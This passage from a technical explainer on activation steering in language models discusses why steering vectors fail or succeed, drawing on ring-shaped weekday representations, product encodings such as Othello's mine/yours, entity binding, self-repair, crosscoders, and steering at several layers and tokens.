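When u is the position of another day, this is ordinary steering with a difference of means. Other values of u lead to points between days.

As the researchers moved around the curve in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they steered at layer 28, the output changed much more smoothly. On Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions, the same contrast appeared between steering the day's token at layer 2 and steering the answer position at layer 28. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in the output almost directly. A change made earlier in the network passes through more layers, which can suppress some changes and amplify others. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed may therefore result from their choice of layer.

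Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, as expected if each day sits on an activation plateau. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

This evidence is stronger for changes along the ring than for changes across all directions. Along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. Across all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.3 along the ring and about 1 across all directions.

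The pattern might exist only because the model has seven words for days. To check this, the researchers excluded the weekday words from the output and measured how the remaining probabilities changed. The pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

They then looked for what the gaps between days might represent. The steering test in the last section ruled out time of day, an obvious candidate, because the predicted hour barely changed.

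Another candidate was uncertainty about which day it is. But in 6,720 sentences that hedged between two days, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke as the days became more equally likely, rather than sideways towards the other day. When the sentence made the second day more likely, 76–95% of activations lay along that day's spoke. An average over both groups of activations would have fallen between the days, falsely suggesting a gradual transition. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave similar results, though for neighbouring days the groups overlapped too much to separate clearly.

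An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues fits this finding. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to add larger and larger numbers of days, which made it less certain of the answer. The activations for each range of numbers formed a separate circle, and the circles were stacked roughly like a cylinder. Uncertainty affected which circle an activation was on, while the activation's position around the circle still gave the day.

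In ordinary web text, empty gaps between the activations for different days appear only after correcting for the surrounding text. The raw activations for a single day were spread over about 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This cut the spread to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters. Most of the original spread came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement largely intact. Adding the difference between two days to an activation keeps that shift, but replacing the activation with a point on a fixed curve can erase it.

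Gupta and colleagues caution that they studied only one concept, and that it may be unusually likely to form separate states because it has only seven values. They suggest testing concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They also note that a different curve through the same centroids might pass through less sensitive regions, and that researchers don't fully understand what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces.

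### Why a curve can do better

When a curved path gives better intermediate results, the most likely explanation is that the straight path went through activations the model rarely or never produces. The better results don't show that the concept varies continuously along the curve. A curve would also do better if the concept were seven separate states arranged in a ring, because it would pass close to each state in turn while a straight path would cut through the middle. The unsmoothed route between personas also suggests that avoiding unusual activations matters, since most of its benefit in Llama came from staying near recorded ones.

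The case for a continuous curve is much stronger for the means of number lists than for weekdays. Lists with a mean of 350 exist, and Sarfati and colleagues could approximate the probe vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. A researcher could test other concepts similarly by fitting the curve without one value. If activations for that value fall on the curve, and steering to that point produces the value at an early layer as well as a late one, the points between the fitted values probably represent intermediate values. Researchers can't run this test between Monday and Tuesday unless they find inputs whose activations belong there.

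Steering along a curve also doesn't fix every steering failure. Wurgaft and colleagues' straight and curved routes end at the same centroid, so if putting the model in that state doesn't produce the target answer, changing the route won't help. The encoding also need not be nonlinear for the curved route to help. Their weekday curve lies within a linear subspace, and replacing the coordinates in that subspace was enough to change the day.

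## What happens when a concept depends on how directions combine?

If a concept depends on the product of the activations along two directions, the usual method can produce a steering vector of zero, because the average activation is the same with the concept as without it. Pushing along either direction switches the concept on for some inputs and off for others. This kind of combination also explains why linear probes of the Othello model from the first section did poorly on "black or white" but well on "mine or yours".

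### Two directions and their product

Suppose that u and w are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, and that the activation is

h = a·u + b·w,

where a and b are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. The concept is present when a and b have the same sign, so its value is the product ab. Its opposite, "exactly one of the two", is the logical operation exclusive-or.

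The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

If the experimenter pushes along u anyway, adding 2 to a, the product changes by 2b, which is +2 for half the inputs and −2 for the rest.

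| a | b | Product before | After adding 2 to a | After adding 2 to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +9 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | +4 |

If only the sign matters, adding 2 to a flips the concept for the two inputs with a = −1, one from negative to positive and the other from positive to negative. The average effect is zero at every strength, even though u matters for every input. The results for individual inputs would form two groups, one rising by 2 and the other falling by 2, and sorting the inputs by b would separate them perfectly. A badly built vector can also make some inputs rise and others fall, but there is no reason for those changes to depend on b.

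The last column shows that a fixed vector can switch the concept on for every input, although the difference of means would never yield that vector. Subtracting the same vector also switches the concept on, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Adding α to both coordinates raises the average product by α², whether α is positive or negative. An experimenter who expects adding and subtracting a steering vector to have opposite effects might dismiss this vector's effect as general disruption.

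An experimenter who knows b for each input can intervene more precisely by adding αb·u, which pushes the activation along u when b is +1 and against u when b is −1. The product becomes (a + αb)b = ab + α, so it rises by α for every input.

No linear subspace at this layer isolates the product of a and b. Patching the plane that contains u and w transfers the product, but only by transferring a and b as well. The variables a and b each have an ordinary direction, so the encoding counts as linear for them but not for their product.

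### When a later layer stores the result

Two neurons are enough to give the product its own direction. If each neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, then

max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1 = ab.

If the network writes this value along a new direction z, the next layer contains a·u + b·w + ab·z. The difference of means at that layer is 2z, and adding it steers the concept. If steering fails at layer 10 but works at layer 20, the model may have combined two directions between those layers.

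In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) observed a change of this kind in small transformers trained from scratch. Each problem showed three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens that the model had to complete in the same pattern. The right answer depended on both the new tokens and the rule. Li and Webb trained linear probes at the last position on problems with one rule and tested them on problems with the other. In early layers, the probes' predictions followed whether a token played the part of A or B, but from the middle layers on they switched to following which token was the correct answer.

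Large language models also store combinations that have no obvious use to them. In a dataset of statements such as "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy", half start with "Alice" and half with "Bob", and half contain "not". At layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe detects almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. Shuffling the model's weights reduces the probe's accuracy to at most 75%, the highest a linear probe can reach without a separate direction for the combination. Training therefore seems to create the direction, though probes alone can't show that the model uses it.

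Such directions could contaminate steering vectors. Suppose that b is +1 in every example used to build a vector for a. Then a and ab are identical, and the difference of means is 2u + 2z. For inputs with b = −1, raising a from −1 to +1 should lower ab, so the right change is 2u − 2z. The vector therefore raises ab when it should lower it, although it moves a correctly. For this reason, a vector built only from film reviews, for example, might fail on product reviews, even though the model has a linear direction for each feature involved.

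### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's input was only a list of moves, without the state of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

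To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

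They also used the nonlinear probe to intervene on the model. To flip a disc, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board. The model's predictions then changed to fit the new board, which seemed to show that the model used a nonlinear representation.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The same model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

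| Probe | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A separate replication, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same accuracy for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the network.

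Disc colour is a product of two signs, as in the worked example. Let o be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when ot is +1. Because t changes sign during a game, "black" has no consistent direction across the whole game, even though "mine" does. On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" label the same discs, so a linear probe can read either.

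The linear probes had learned very little about colour, despite their 75% accuracy. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76%.

Nanda and colleagues then steered the model by adding a probe direction to the residual stream at every layer. They tested 1,000 altered boards and counted as errors the legal moves the model missed and the illegal moves it predicted. When the alteration flipped a disc, the model made 2.72 errors per board without intervention, 0.12 with the gradient method and 0.10 with the added vector. When the alteration removed a disc, the corresponding figures were 2.73, 0.11 and 0.02.

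The product may also explain why the earlier intervention worked. Because the derivative of ot with respect to o is t, gradient descent towards "black" pushes towards "mine" when black is about to move and towards "yours" when white is. The nonlinear probe could supply the right sign for each position while the model itself used linear directions for ownership. Successful intervention through a nonlinear probe therefore does not by itself show that the encoding is nonlinear.

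An ordinary steering vector for "black", averaged over both players' turns, would mostly have cancelled out. Someone who tried only that vector could have reported that steering failed, even though the model represents the information linearly and uses it on almost every move.

Nanda and colleagues caution that whether an encoding counts as linear depends partly on the choice of variable. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a model stored the squared distance, we could describe this as a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of its square. In Othello, ownership is a justified choice of variable because the rules depend on it and adding its direction changes the model's moves correctly.

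Even these directions are combinations of a different sort. The linear probes use 192 of them, one for each pairing of 64 squares with three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each state. It converts the activation into a matrix B by a linear map and scores each pairing as

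r_sᵀ B f_c.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Multiplying its parts recovered directions close to those of the linear probes. Interventions with either kind of probe brought errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. So the model can combine squares with states and still have a fixed steering vector for "this square is mine", because each pairing has its own direction in the activation.

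### Matching names to countries

Language models have a similar problem when they must keep track of which facts belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked it to name the city where one of them lives.

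They found that the model marks the name and the country in each pair with matching vectors, which they call binding IDs. The activation for a country is approximately

f(country) + b(k),

where k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Names have similar vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's. If the two IDs count as +1 and −1, a name and a country belong together when the product of their IDs is +1.

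Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 samples. To swap the IDs of the countries, they added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy, measured against the original passage, was 99–100% without intervention and fell to 0–3% when they swapped the IDs of either the countries or the names. When they swapped both, accuracy returned to 97–99%. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

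The answer depends on the name's ID and the country's ID together, so neither ID contains it alone. Changing a country's ID makes the answer wrong unless the names' IDs have changed too. Adding the same vector to both countries would not swap their IDs, because the difference between the IDs would stay the same.

The vectors can transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt estimated differences from a task about coloured shapes, used them in the task about capitals with three pairs, and got 71% accuracy, where chance is 33%. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound information in a different way. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces binding to a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which names and attributes appear in the passage, and reports that this subspace affects which names the model pairs with which attributes.

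Whether a model develops a variable of this kind can depend on its training data. In the ABA and ABB task, Li and Webb steered with a difference of means, replacing the average activation for one role with the average for the other at every layer. When any token could play either role in training, 98% of these interventions changed the model's answer to the one the opposite rule required. When each token always played the same role in training, the success rate fell to almost zero, although the model still answered ordinary test problems almost perfectly. It had probably learned which role went with which token instead of working out the role from the pattern, so it solved the task without the variable that Li and Webb were trying to change.

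### Linear concepts that overlap

Steering could affect similar inputs differently even if every concept had its own fixed direction. A model with more concepts than dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles, so some must overlap. If three concepts have directions 120° apart in a plane, moving an activation by 1 along one direction also moves it by −½ along each of the others.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, build an account of unreliable steering on this overlap. Let r represent the model's output for one input, and let r_c represent a fluent output that expresses the target concept. They write the change from one to the other as

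r_c − r = Σ αᵢaᵢ,

where each aᵢ is the fixed direction of a concept and αᵢ is how much that concept has to change for this input. They then describe the surroundings of the input as a cylinder.

- The central axis is the line from r to r_c.
- The normal plane is at right angles to the axis. Each concept's contribution has a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it. The plane contains the perpendicular part of the target concept and the main direction among the perpendicular parts of the others.
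- The sensitive sector is the range of directions within the plane in which the target concept outweighs the others. If a steering vector leans that way, the concept should appear at a low strength. If it leans the other way, the concept should appear late or not at all.

A difference of means is computed from many inputs, so it usually won't align exactly with the axis of any particular input. Gao and colleagues show that an experimenter can't reliably work out the sensitive sector from the axis and the steering vector. With more concepts than dimensions, different sets of αᵢ can produce the same axis but different sensitive sectors.

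Some of this follows from the definitions. The perpendicular parts always cancel, for instance, because the axis is defined as the direction of the sum. That the target concept must outweigh the others is a further assumption. On this account, the model encodes concepts linearly along fixed directions, so adding a vector changes each concept by the same amount for every input. Any difference in its effect between inputs must therefore come from a nonlinearity in how the model turns competing concepts into text.

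Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, using another language model to judge whether the responses expressed the concept and made sense. In one experiment, they multiplied the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis by 1 − ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. As ρ increased, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the responses also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but a much simpler explanation is that the procedure shortens the vector, and a shorter vector should need more strength both to produce the concept and to disrupt the text.

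They also compared pairs of inputs. If the axis determined the sensitive sector, inputs with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation between the similarity of the axes and the difference in strength was −0.034, which is not statistically significant. This fits the hypothesis, but the correlation would also be weak if the measurement of when the concept first appears were noisy, or if the concept depended on a product of two directions.

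For individual inputs, Gao and colleagues optimised steering vectors at 20 lengths and used those vectors' three main directions of variation to define the axis and plane. As they moved along the axis, some directions in the plane consistently made the target response more likely and others made it less likely. This is better evidence that sideways pushes matter and that their effect depends on direction. It doesn't show that overlapping concepts cause the pattern, because nobody has observed the underlying concept directions.

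The hypothesis is still a useful alternative to nonlinear encoding, because under it steering can fail on individual inputs even if every concept is linear. It is also compatible with Bhattarai and Alhanai's finding that simple statistics predict steerability across whole datasets, since it makes only the outcome for a single input hard to predict. A product of two directions should be easier to detect. If one readable property, such as whose turn it is, predicts which inputs steering moves the wrong way, the model is probably combining that property with the direction being tested.

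### An intervention that varies with context

When the right push depends on the input, an intervention can compute it from the input. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, do this by changing the model's attention weights instead of adding a vector. In each attention layer, every token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the score for attention from token i to token j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d. MetaSteer adds a small trained matrix to the weights that produce the queries and keys, and others to the weights for the values and the output. If the queries and keys change by Δq and Δk, the score changes by

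(qᵢ·Δkⱼ + Δqᵢ·kⱼ + Δqᵢ·Δkⱼ) / √d.

Every term multiplies a quantity from one token by a quantity from another. The trained matrices stay fixed, but their effect on the activations varies with the context.

Jafari and colleagues trained the matrices once for each of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many concepts, and tested them on new concepts and benchmarks. On AxBench, which scores responses for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, MetaSteer scored 1.51–1.62 out of 2, compared with 0.97–1.53 for prompting. On a test of steering the language of the response, it beat the reference method for all six models, by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On a personality test, MetaSteer and the reference method scored within 0.05 points of each other.

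Jafari and colleagues also steered emotions in games about dividing money, and checked whether behaviour changed in the same direction as it does in people. MetaSteer scored 15–22 out of 30 and beat the reference method in five of the six models. The average score by chance would be 15, so the lower scores are weak evidence of control.

None of these results shows that the gains come from varying the push. The adapted model receives the concept along with the instruction, so training may have made it better at following descriptions of concepts. The AxBench comparison is with prompting, not with a fixed steering vector.

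Comparing MetaSteer with ordinary steering vectors gives more direct evidence about geometry. For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues averaged the change that MetaSteer made to the activations and measured its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means vector. Similarity was higher for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for concepts such as how to frame an argument. They acknowledge that low similarity does not rule out some other fixed direction.

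Averaging also hides the case in which context matters most. In the product example, the ideal push αb·u is right for every input, but its average over all inputs is zero. A more informative test would be to steer with MetaSteer's average change as a fixed vector. If this worked as well as the full method, the concept would not need a push that varies with context. If it failed, the individual changes could show whether different inputs needed opposite pushes along the same direction.

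## What happens when a concept is spread over layers and token positions?

If a model represents a concept at several layers or token positions, steering at one of them can fail even with the right vector, because the others still hold the old value. Removing the concept from one place can fail for the same reason, so neither failure shows that the place is irrelevant. To test whether it matters, researchers have to change several places at once, but adding a vector in more places also makes the overall intervention stronger.

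### Copies, build-up and movement

A model may hold copies of the same information at several token positions, any of which later layers can read.

Several layers may also build up one representation at a single position. Suppose four layers each add a quarter of a vector v. Deleting one layer's output leaves three-quarters of v in the residual stream. But an experimenter can still add all of v at once after the fourth layer, so gradual build-up alone doesn't prevent steering at a single site. Steering at an earlier layer could still fail if the model represents the partly built concept along a different direction there.

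In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) separate the effect an instruction has accumulated by a given layer from the effect added at that layer. The accumulated effect at layer ℓ is the difference between the model's activations with and without the instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. To find the local effect, they run layer ℓ on activations that already carry the accumulated effect from earlier layers, but replace the activations at the instruction's tokens with unsteered ones. The local effect is the part of the layer's output that this replacement removes. Steering at one layer imitates the accumulated effect, while steering at every layer imitates the local effects.

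Attention can also move information from one token position to another. After that, changing the activation at the original position comes too late to affect the answer, although a probe can still read the concept there. This happened with the weekday questions, where the answer came to depend on the last token at about layer 17. Patching the whole activation at each layer and position reveals the move, because patching the original position has less effect in later layers while patching the new one has more. Once the move is complete, changing the new position alone is enough, unlike when the model relies on several copies of the information.

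### Four copies

Suppose four token positions each hold a copy of a concept, and a behaviour appears when at least k copies are present. If an experimenter starts with a prompt that has all four copies, the behaviour disappears after 5 − k removals. If the prompt starts with none, the behaviour appears after k additions.

| Copies needed (k) | Remove one of four | Removals needed | Add one to none | Additions needed |
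|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no change | 4 | behaviour appears | 1 |
| 2 | no change | 3 | no change | 2 |
| 3 | no change | 2 | no change | 3 |
| 4 | behaviour disappears | 1 | no change | 4 |
| Copies irrelevant | no change | none works | no change | none works |

If one copy is enough, removing one fails because the other three remain, while adding one succeeds. If all four are needed, removing one succeeds and adding one fails. If two or three are needed, both single-site tests fail, so their results can't distinguish a relevant copy from an irrelevant one. Only intervening on several copies at once can do that. For example, when three copies are needed (k = 3), removing any two succeeds.

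*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this using logic gates. It distinguishes OR gates, where any one input is enough, from AND gates, which need every input, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. Tests that remove information can't recover a complete OR gate, and tests that restore it can't recover a complete AND gate. Either kind of test can recover an ADDER gate.

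Steering is easier when the model sums the contributions of the copies. If each of four copies adds 1 to the log-odds of a behaviour, pushing one copy four times as hard makes up for leaving the other three alone. If the model instead counts how many copies are present, steering at a single position can't make up for the others, however strong it is.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a silent backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. They therefore remove the main components first and look for others whose removal now matters more than before. If E(A) is the effect of removing A, the interaction between two components is

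I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

With four copies and k = 3, E(A) and E(B) are both zero, so the interaction is the whole effect.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to produce "Mary". Removing all three reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups make up for some of the loss.

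Ranking heads by how much their removal effect grew placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the 94% figure fell to 40%. The result therefore depends on which heads they removed, not only on how much the removal disrupted the model.

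### Later layers compensate for changes

Compensation of this kind, known as self-repair, is common. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts, the top answer's score often fell by much less than the layer's direct contribution to it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss.

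Part of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer but now reduced it less. McGrath and colleagues had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the model can't have learned the repair by training with missing parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's score but replacing the head's output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and its prediction improved.

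They attribute possibly 30% of this repair to the rescaling that models apply before the unembedding. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual-stream vector, so rescaling it to a standard length enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the lengths before and after, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution).

If the original score is 15, the direct loss is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in length therefore offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has taken over.

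A newer study suggests that much self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one and moved these neurons gradually from their value on one statement (λ = 1) to their value on the other (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer:

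E(λ) = c + γλ.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the units moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). A backup that switched on only in an emergency would instead stay flat and then jump. In this account, the later units always counteract the main signal, and removing it just lets their contributions rise.

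The proportion of counterweights may be unusual, because Ahmad and colleagues measured it on one task, in units they picked for writing words related to truth or falsity. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2-small's name task behaved the same way. Gong and colleagues' figures also fit, since the supposedly dormant backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed anything. The two studies of rescaling agree less well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, though their intervention was quite different from Rushing and Nanda's.

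Backups and counterweights both resist removal, but only counterweights resist the addition of a steering vector, because backups take over only when something is missing. If counterweights cancel a share g of any push, adding αv has the effect of adding (1 − g)αv. With g = 0.7, the experimenter would need a little over three times the strength to get the same result. Increasing the strength compensates only while the response stays linear, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off once they pushed the neurons well past their value on the opposite statement.

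*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar opposition during ordinary processing. In five of seven model families, all but GPT-2 and Phi, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, whereas two random vectors with 4,096 entries would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion.

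They then worked out which directions the next layer counteracts. If J is the matrix of derivatives of that layer's output with respect to its input, a small push u leaves the layer as u + Ju. Along many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, Ju cancelled u almost completely, while along others it strengthened u by about half. A steering vector made up mostly of cancelled directions could therefore be nearly gone one layer later. The information isn't necessarily lost, because the layer may have used it to produce related output along another direction.

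Patrawala and colleagues did not test steering, but they suggest that correction may explain why some steering experiments have had to raise a feature to ten times its highest normal value. Activation plateaus would also make such large increases necessary. Measuring how much of the vector remains after the next layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Looking for features that span layers

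An ordinary sparse autoencoder looks at one layer at a time, so it can't tell whether similar features at layers 10 and 11 are the same. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version that covers many layers, in a note they described as preliminary. A crosscoder reads the residual stream at every layer, computes one shared list of feature strengths z, and uses it to rebuild every layer:

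z = f(Σ E_ℓ h_ℓ), ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ z.

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, E_ℓ and D_ℓ are learned matrices, and f leaves only a few entries of z above zero. The crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction at each layer, so one feature can represent a concept whose direction changes with depth.

A cross-layer transcoder predicts what the MLPs add to the stream instead of the stream itself. In the standard set-up, which *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes, each feature reads from one layer s and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

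ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{s→ℓ} a_s, summed over all s ≤ ℓ.

As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains, a single feature can then stand for computation that the model spreads over many layers.

A feature can appear at many layers without being a distributed encoding, because the residual stream carries a vector from layer 5 through to layer 20 unless something removes it. A crosscoder will show this vector as one feature at sixteen layers, even though the model wrote it only once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this merging as an advantage, because it removes duplicates that would clutter a diagram of the model's computation. But to explain why steering failed, we need to know whether one vector persisted or sixteen layers each contributed. Deleting the vector where it first appears removes a persisting feature from all later layers, but leaves most of a feature that many layers build independently.

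*fmxcoders* (2026) reports that real models have both features that rely on a single layer and features that draw on several, but that standard crosscoders are poor at finding the second kind. On average, only one or two layers determined whether a standard crosscoder's feature was active, even though the feature looked distributed because the sizes of its output vectors were spread evenly over the layers. During training, the paper's improved method penalises features that rely on a single layer, so the number of distributed features it finds depends partly on that penalty.

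Cross-layer transcoders avoid the persistence problem because they model only what each MLP adds. But they can make a chain of steps look like one step. If layer 5 writes something that causes layer 8 to write something else, a single feature that writes to both layers may predict the outputs as well as two separate features would. Intervening at layer 5 while holding layer 8 fixed would show which description is right.

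### Does steering at more layers help?

Steering at several layers often works better than steering at one, but not always. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary difference-of-means vectors, applied at one layer and at several, with its own method. That method finds features that occur together at different layers and point in similar directions, averages their directions at each layer, and adds the averages at all the chosen layers. The table gives the reduction in the unwanted behaviour for settings that kept the text acceptably fluent.

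| Model and behaviour | Ordinary vector, one layer | Ordinary vectors, several layers | CircuitSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxic continuations | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| Gemma-2-2B, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic continuations | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.091 |

In three other comparisons, including sycophancy in both models, neither ordinary method reduced the behaviour by 0.02 at acceptable fluency, but CircuitSteer did. Reducing sycophancy may not require steering at several layers, because another method that steers at a single layer also reduced it slightly in Llama. Each test used only 50 prompts that called for the behaviour, so small differences in the table mean little.

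Saadatinia and colleagues argue that repeated pushes stop later layers from undoing the first one. They also found that combining features without checking their directions made the text much less fluent on the hardest behaviours. This fits the idea that a concept's direction can change between layers, so vectors for different layers may work against each other.

Results elsewhere depend on the model. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from changes to a model's weights. In Qwen, steering at all layers instead of one raised the average score for the intended behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2%. It made little difference in Gemma (32.0% to 34.3%) and reduced the score in Mistral (42.5% to 35.4%). *Where to Steer* (2026) finds that the benefit also depends on the behaviour and on how the experimenter built the vector, with clearer gains for open-ended text.

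Steering can fail when applied to all layers at once and still work when applied to only a few of them. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test item where the target answer started at a probability of 8%. Steering all 32 layers raised it to only 16%, while steering layers 19, 20 and 21 raised it to 100%. A single item doesn't show how often this happens.

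### Steering at more tokens

Most steering experiments add the vector at every token the model generates, which may be unnecessary. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026, *A Coin Flip Per Token*) steered randomly selected tokens without changing the steering strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of tokens kept at least 75% of the effect, about as much as expected if each token contributed equally.

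The toxicity result could mean that the steered tokens are redundant, as the four copies are when one is enough. It could also mean that full steering was stronger than necessary, so halving it made little difference. The best steering strength rose as Eshraghi and colleagues steered fewer tokens, so strength and frequency are at least partly interchangeable.

In theory, steering a single token position can sometimes have the same effect as a whole instruction. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, for a given input state, adding the right vector to existing tokens can make an attention layer produce the same output as adding a prompt would. The outputs may no longer match when the state changes. Longer prompts and more steered tokens can make the match harder to preserve, because they add conditions that the same vector has to satisfy.

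### Separating more sites from a larger dose

When steering at ten layers works and steering at one does not, the concept may be distributed, or the single push may have been too weak. If an experimenter adds αv at n layers and the layers' own outputs do not change in response, the total displacement is nαv. If the vectors added at different layers have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the displacement is √n·α times as long as one vector. Steering all 32 layers of a model at the usual strength therefore moves the activations between about 6 and 32 times as far as steering one layer.

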